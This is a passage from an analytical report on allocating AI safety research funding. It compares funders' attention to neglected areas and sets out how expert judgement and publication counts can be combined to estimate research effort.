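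The letter attributes the expansion to more capable models, which it says had made safety experiments more tractable and left the field short of money and people rather than useful research directions. This is a claim about the marginal return on technical safety research in general, and it doesn't explain why one of the 21 areas deserved more funding than another. Someone could test whether the stars affected funding by sorting the 200 grants into the 21 areas and comparing the totals.

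### Do funders select for neglect?

Coefficient Giving says it aims to make progress on the "most important and neglected problems", and its staff assess neglect in some of their work. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which advertises fellowships with the funder's technical team, says fellows may interview outside experts and write reports on the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible projects. Fellows may also help write a future funding call, which involves reading the literature and asking many people for their views.

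Experts could therefore greatly influence grants through conversations with grantmakers, without any published survey. Grantmakers may learn more from these conversations than from a survey, since they can ask why an expert favours an area and whether the expert knows who else is funding it. But outsiders can't check whom the staff consulted, or whether most of those people already shared the staff's outlook.

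In January 2026, Coefficient Giving closed its request for proposals on AI governance so that staff could spend more time identifying gaps and addressing them. The grantmaker who wrote about the staff shortage describes choosing a gap, finding a strong founder and helping them start an organisation. Possible projects included a scorecard of AI companies, better monitoring of models' written reasoning and more specialised outside auditors. The funder has since launched Project Tailwind to find people who could start such organisations.

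This approach can reach areas that a call would miss, because a call only works if somebody is ready to apply. It also takes much more staff time per dollar. In his letter, Coefficient Giving's chief executive warns that a funder might think it has all the answers and treat grant recipients almost like subcontractors. If the funder misjudges a gap, there may be no independent applicants to suggest that the problem lies elsewhere.

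Other programmes differ in how much weight they give to neglect:

| Programme | Money | What it looks for | Selects for neglect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's new organisations | Part of about $1 billion in 2026 | Gaps that applicants haven't filled | Yes |
| Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 call | Up to $10 million | Work that companies are unlikely to do anyway, among other things | Yes |
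| Foresight Institute | About $5 million a year | Projects it wants to see more of | Partly |
| UK Alignment Project | £27 million | Relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and a capable team | Indirectly |
| Thinking Machines | No total given | Relevance, feasibility, sound measurement and simplicity | No |

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports emerging technologies, decides in advance which kinds of project it wants to fund. *Foresight Institute AI safety RFPs in automation security* asks for open-source AI agents that automate research and for systems that forecast developments in AI. Asking for more work in an area is a weak claim of neglect, because a funder could want more work in a crowded area. The grants are also small, typically from $10,000 to over $300,000 according to Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant*, so they are better suited to testing an idea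 than to building up an area.

The UK Alignment Project comes closer to selecting for neglect, because its call, *The Alignment Project*, states an aim of increasing the "scale and diversity of ideas and approaches" in alignment research. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Its criteria included innovation, but an innovative proposal can still belong to a crowded area.

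One of its grants went to a topic that ranked low in the 2025 survey. Economists including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT will apply mechanism design to aligning and controlling AI. Mechanism design came 64th of 76 topics, though the survey topic was about cooperation between AI agents. The research could still be a good choice, since a topic with a low average rating can include an excellent proposal. The funder pools money from governments, companies and philanthropists, so they can also avoid each paying to fill the same gap.

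The founders of a specialist fund judge its area to be neglected when they create the fund. The Cooperative AI Foundation supports cooperative AI whether or not the area is still small, and its *Research Grants 2025* (2025) gave more specific descriptions of the topics it wanted. AE Studio similarly builds its research around approaches it considers neglected. Both have a reason to keep believing their areas need more work, so they may be slow to notice if others have filled the gap.

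AI companies may not consider neglect at all when they award grants. Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grants* programme offers model access and support for up to six months. Its criteria would favour a practical project in a crowded area over a less certain one in an area nobody is studying.

### When funders influence the experts

Funders can also influence experts. Open Philanthropy's guide linked to hundreds of papers and posts, suggested about 100 projects, and was meant to help technical people who were new to alignment. The call told applicants who were considering several areas to avoid those with a high bar and ideally choose a starred one. A newcomer choosing between topics would naturally take the stars as expert advice.

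The funder wanted this kind of influence. In an earlier recruitment post, *New roles on my team*, the head of its technical safety team said the team aimed to "build thriving fields in high priority research areas". If the team succeeds, those areas will have more papers, more senior researchers and more people who believe in them.

Such growth could affect later surveys. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had published papers, and a funded topic produces more papers and therefore more possible respondents. If those respondents rate their own subject highly, the next survey will seem to confirm the funder's choice.

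This influence may have slightly affected the 2025 survey, which accepted answers until 4 March, so some respondents had probably seen the call. Both the funder and the respondents favoured AI control, but that could easily be because they had read the same research. To separate the two explanations, an organiser could ask respondents who funds them and whether they had read the call, then compare the ratings. The answers would have to stay anonymous, since few researchers would want to criticise their funder's priorities openly.

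Experts can also influence funding by nominating researchers for grants. According to *Grantmaking*, FAR.AI's page about its own grants, Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI $12 million to pass on to other researchers. FAR.AI considered only people nominated by experts with strong track records, because it lacked the staff to assess more. However, experts are likely to nominate people they know, and an area with no established experts might receive no nominations.

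### How much of the literature can funders steer?

Safety funders or organisations are directly connected to only 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 checked in the three-conference count.

Philanthropy's direct share is probably even smaller, since the organisations counted include companies such as Google DeepMind, which pay for their own research. Among philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy is acknowledged most often, in 120 of the roughly 2,300 papers from all years, or about 5%. The Long-Term Future Fund is next, with ten. These counts miss some support, because researchers at an organisation with a general grant may not thank its funder in every paper.

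Funders also affect research by paying to train people. Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 in 2019 to the student project that later became MATS, whose first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. It led 48 papers in the three-conference count, more than any other organisation. Many later grants contributed to this growth, and some of the alumni would have entered the field anyway, but a small early grant can still have effects that do not appear in a count of acknowledgements.

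Direct grants can make the biggest difference in small areas. If a conference paper costs $250,000, $10 million would fund 40 papers. These would add only 6% to the 657 interpretability papers in the count, but would nearly double the 45 on multi-agent safety. If four funders each spent $10 million on multi-agent safety without consulting one another, they would fund 160 papers, more than three times as many as the area had published at the counted conferences in eight years.

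## How can expert judgement and effort data be combined to allocate effort?

Before putting $10 million into a small area such as multi-agent safety, a funder needs to know how much effort already exists, how much of it is relevant, how important the problem is and what additional funding would achieve. Publication and funding data are better than expert judgement for measuring existing effort, but experts are better at judging relevance and importance. Estimating what additional funding would achieve requires both, though good proposals that other funders turned down may be more useful than either.

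### Which source for which question?

| Question | Better source | What the other source adds |
|---|---|---|
| How much effort exists? | Counts of papers, money and people | Experts know about some unpublished work |
| How much of it is relevant? | Experts who read a random sample | A full list of papers to sample from |
| How important is the problem? | Experts, including some from outside the area | Very little |
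| What would the next dollar achieve? | Experts and recent grant applications | The current size of the area |

Counts measure effort better than expert judgement does, partly because other people can repeat and correct them. To estimate an area's share of effort, an expert would also need to know the size of every other area, and few specialists can read that widely in a field growing so quickly.

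Experts can judge how relevant and important a research area is, which publication and funding data can't show. The marginal return on more work also depends on how much effort the area already receives, which the data can help estimate.

### Do specialists know how much research exists?

Nobody seems to have tested this in AI safety. Studies of other fields suggest that specialists can name their field's main subjects but estimate each subject's share poorly, especially when the share is small.

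The most direct test comes from international relations, which textbooks divide into schools of thought. For example, realists explain world politics mainly by power, while liberals emphasise institutions, trade and domestic politics. In *The International Relations Discipline, 1980-2006*, Maliniak, Oakes and colleagues (2007) asked scholars at American universities what percentage of the literature belonged to each school, then compared the answers with articles from 12 leading journals.

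The 1,112 scholars who took part in 2006 estimated that realism made up nearly 30% of current work, liberalism nearly 27% and constructivism, which emphasises norms and identity, 17%. Those estimates total more than 70%, but in the journals the three schools and Marxism together made up at most 50% of articles in any year. Most articles either advanced a theory from outside the four schools or advanced no theory.

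The scholars' estimates were least accurate for the smallest schools of thought. In an earlier survey, they estimated that Marxism made up 19% of the literature in the 1980s, but it accounted for 8% of articles in 1982 and less than 1% by 1991. They estimated constructivism's share at 10% in the same decade, although it did not emerge in the journals until the early 1990s.

The survey format explains some of the error. Respondents to the earlier survey chose ranges such as 10–25%, the researchers used the midpoints, and the averages for the 1980s added up to 126%. Scaling the averages down to total 100% still leaves Marxism at 15%, nearly double its share in 1982. The scholars were also recalling a period at least 14 years earlier. A better explanation for the errors about current work may be that introductory courses still spent a lot of time on the main schools. If AI safety researchers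 judge the size of research areas by what training programmes teach, they could make similar mistakes.

The journal count is also limited because it left out books. *International Relations in the US Academy* (Maliniak, Oakes and colleagues, 2011) describes a later version with 2,806 articles. Two people classified each article and agreed more than 80% of the time, so the classification was fairly reliable. A senior researcher settled disagreements.

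Counting books as well as journal articles can change estimates of where research effort goes. International relations journals published more quantitative research than any other kind, yet 72% of scholars said they mainly used qualitative methods. According to a post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations, 58% of the books in one sample used qualitative methods and only 9% used quantitative ones. Someone who looked only at journals could wrongly conclude that most scholars used methods that were unusual in their field. Counting only conference papers could be misleading in the same way for AI safety.

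Experts did better in a second comparison, from public administration. In *The Internal Perceptions Gap in European Public Administration*, Curry, Bromfield and Tudor compared a 2014 survey of 299 European academics with 18,545 articles from 2014 to 2024. The academics correctly named governance and the reform and performance of public management as central themes. They were less sure about trends, since 7.4% listed governance as a rising theme and 4.0% as a declining one. Curry and colleagues didn't ask for percentages, so this is a weaker test than the one in international relations.

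People don't even report their own output very accurately. *Loss of New Ideas* (2021) compared the number of papers scientists said they had published with the number listed in a publication database. The correlation was 0.71 for 2019 and 0.75 for 2020, and the most productive scientists tended to report fewer papers than the database listed. Database errors may explain some of the difference, but people probably don't know the output of a whole field better than their own.

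### Pooling two estimates

Suppose an expert thinks an area gets 2% of the field's effort, while a count gives 6%. On questions like this, the expert is typically wrong by a factor of 3 and the count by a factor of 2. Since these errors are factors rather than percentage points, we average the logarithms of the two estimates and give more weight to the more accurate one. Each weight is 1 divided by the squared logarithm of the typical error:

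expert's weight = 1 ÷ (ln 3)² ≈ 0.83,

count's weight = 1 ÷ (ln 2)² ≈ 2.08.

The pooled estimate is then

ln(share in %) = (0.83 × ln 2 + 2.08 × ln 6) ÷ (0.83 + 2.08) ≈ 1.48,

where the 2 and 6 are the two percentages. This gives a share of about 4.4%. The typical error falls to a factor of about 1.8, so a reasonable range is 2.4% to 7.9%.

That improvement depends on the two errors being independent. An expert who knows the area mainly from conference papers will miss much the same work as a count of conference papers. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the expert falls from 28% to 11%, and the pooled estimate rises to 5.3%. The typical error is then a factor of 1.98, hardly better than with the count alone. An expert who has worked inside an AI company could therefore be more useful than one who has read more papers, even if both make equally large errors.

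Pooling also fails if the two estimates describe different areas. The expert may mean only research on agents with different owners, while the count includes all safety research on interacting agents. Both estimates could then be right, but the pooled estimate of 4.4% would not be the share of either area. Changing the definition of multi-agent safety could change its share from about 2% to 20%, a bigger effect than either error in the example.

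With these errors, two independent estimates of the same area would typically differ by a factor of up to 3.7, so 2% and 6% are compatible. If the count had given 40%, the disagreement would be a warning sign, and it would be better to check the definitions than to average the estimates.

### A procedure for funders

Conservation scientists have combined expert judgement with effort data. In *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, Jucker, Wintle and colleagues asked 222 people to rate how relevant each question was to protecting biodiversity. They measured effort by counting review papers on each question. Twenty-one questions had above-average relevance but below-average effort, including several about freshwater ecosystems.

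Finding 21 gaps is unsurprising, because this method nearly always finds some. If relevance and effort were unrelated, about 25 of 100 questions would fall in the top half for relevance and the bottom half for effort. Jucker and colleagues found a weak correlation of 0.29, which lowers the expected number to about 20. The list is useful for choosing between questions, but it can't show that conservation research as a whole is badly allocated.

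A funder of AI safety could improve on this method. It should first define the border of each research area and what it means by "neglected". For example, it could ask whether another $10 million for research on AI agents with different owners would do more good than the same sum for interpretability. Specialists may not agree on the border. *Mega‐map of systematic reviews and evidence and gap maps*, which covers research on child well-being, reports that two roundtables did not produce full agreement on its categories. If specialists disagree, the funder can report one figure for a narrow border and another for a wide one.

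The next step is to show experts the counts before they answer. The organiser could first ask them to guess the area's share of papers and staff. Comparing these guesses with the counts would take little extra work and provide a test that AI safety lacks. Seeing the counts might influence experts too much, especially if the counts are poor. In the experiment in *Status drives how we cite* (2020), a random 15% of respondents saw how often other researchers had cited a paper before they rated it, and the rest did not. A survey of AI safety researchers could measure the influence of the counts in the same way, by showing them to a random half and comparing the two groups' answers.

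Assigning topics to raters at random would also help. Jucker and colleagues gave each respondent ten random questions and got about 22 ratings per question, compared with about five per topic in the 2025 AI safety survey. People gave higher scores to subjects they knew well, so letting them choose what to rate could favour topics with many enthusiasts. With random assignment, some raters will know little about a topic, but weighting the conservation ratings by familiarity hardly changed the results.

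Experts should then identify research missing from the counts. For *Occupational health and safety regulatory interventions to improve the work environment*, a map of studies on workplace safety, researchers sent experts a list of the studies they had found and asked for any others. In AI safety, the question should also cover unfinished and private work. Arb Research admits on its *Methodology* page that its review mostly captured work that is easy to turn into a paper.

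Experts can identify many papers that other search methods miss. McManus, Wilson and colleagues (1998), in *Review of the usefulness of contacting other experts*, describe a search for studies of medical tests that doctors can do without a laboratory. They sent questionnaires to 346 academics and companies, and 156 replied. Of the 102 papers that met the review's criteria, database searches found 50 and respondents named 40. The review would have missed 24 papers without the respondents.

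Two incomplete lists can also give a rough estimate of what both miss. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* used this formula to estimate how many infections went unrecorded:

estimated total = (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1,

where *a* and *b* are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of items on both. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* applied the same general approach to literature searches. In the review of medical tests, the experts named 40 relevant papers, the other methods found 78, and 16 were on both lists. The formula gives about 190 papers, 88 more than anyone found.

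That estimate is probably far too high, because a further search found nothing new. The formula assumes that the lists are independent, but the experts may have been especially good at naming papers that databases missed. In AI safety, the estimate would probably be too low. Experts and conference counts both favour well-known papers, so their lists would overlap heavily and make the literature look more complete than it is.

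The funder should also audit a sample of papers for relevance. Jucker and colleagues found 6,934 review papers through keyword searches, but after reading the titles and abstracts, they judged that only 2,142 (31%) addressed the question. Counting all of them would have made the effort look more than three times as large as it was.

The sample has to be big enough to settle the choice between areas. In the earlier example of areas A and B, the large area was the better choice if less than a quarter of its spending was relevant. If 30% of a sample of 100 papers are relevant, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 21% to 39%, so it could still be below a quarter. With 400 papers, the range narrows to about 26% to 34%. At three minutes per abstract, reading 400 takes 20 hours, or 40 if two people judge each one. For a small area, they could read every abstract.

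To learn what more money would buy, the funder can *ask other funders which good proposals they turned down*. The UK Alignment Project, for example, turned down 41 shortlisted proposals. If these included $8 million of multi-agent research that reviewers thought nearly as good as the winners, that would be strong evidence that the area could use another $8 million. If they included only $500,000 of such research, extra money might first have to go towards attracting new researchers, even if experts rate the subject highly. Rejected proposals don't cover people who never applied, so the funder should also ask specialists who might enter the area if money were available.

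Finally, the funder should *date the result* and decide when to repeat the exercise. O'Brien and colleagues note that new safety problems, including some raised by reasoning models, had emerged since their survey closed in early 2025, and they suggest a continuously updated version. Large grants can make an answer out of date even faster. It would be sensible to repeat the exercise every year, and sooner if somebody commits more money to an area than it received the year before.

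### Could one source be enough?

A funder with little time might prefer to rely mainly on experts, who can judge importance, recognise irrelevant papers and know about work that isn't public. A count provides none of this information. Database searches also miss much of the research on complicated subjects. *Effectiveness and efficiency of search methods in systematic reviews of complex evidence* describes a large review in which planned searches found only 30% of the 495 sources. Personal knowledge and contacts supplied 24%, and following up leads such as references supplied 51%. Planned searches may also do badly in AI safety, because the field is young and its terms change quickly.

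However, experts' suggestions are often wrong or unnecessary. In the review of medical tests, respondents suggested 338 different papers, of which only 40 met the criteria. *Searching for qualitative research for inclusion in systematic reviews* mentions a project in which experts and citation searches together found just three of 44 studies. In *Modular literature review*, which tested a method for setting health priorities, the review already included every study the expert panel suggested.

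Researchers also tend to favour what they know. *Quantifying perceived impact of scientific publications* (2016) found that researchers were biased towards their own papers when judging impact, perhaps because they knew those papers best. Experts are still necessary for judging importance, but these problems are good reasons to check their claims about the size of an area and to include people who don't work in it.

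The case for relying mainly on data is that others can check it and it doesn't depend on who attends a summit. Data can also help predict where other people's money will go. *Research Portfolio Analysis and Topic Prominence* (2017) divided the scientific literature into about 100,000 topics and scored each one's prominence. Prominence alone explained more than a third of the variation between topics in later funding. A funder could use such scores to avoid areas that others are about to fund, which is hard to do by asking experts one at a time.

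But almost two-thirds of the variation remained unexplained, and predictions may be worse for areas as small and new as AI control. A prominence score also predicts where money will go rather than where it would do the most good. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) warns students that many real research gaps are unimportant, and that AI tools often label a gap important without giving evidence. Anyone who uses a language model to search a research map for neglected areas therefore still needs specialists to judge the results.

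If a funder can afford only one source, it should probably choose expert judgement, because effort data contain almost no information about importance. It can still use a quick search to check experts' claims about how many people work on a problem. If an expert says that hardly anyone does and the search finds 500 papers, somebody should read a sample of them before the funder commits any money.
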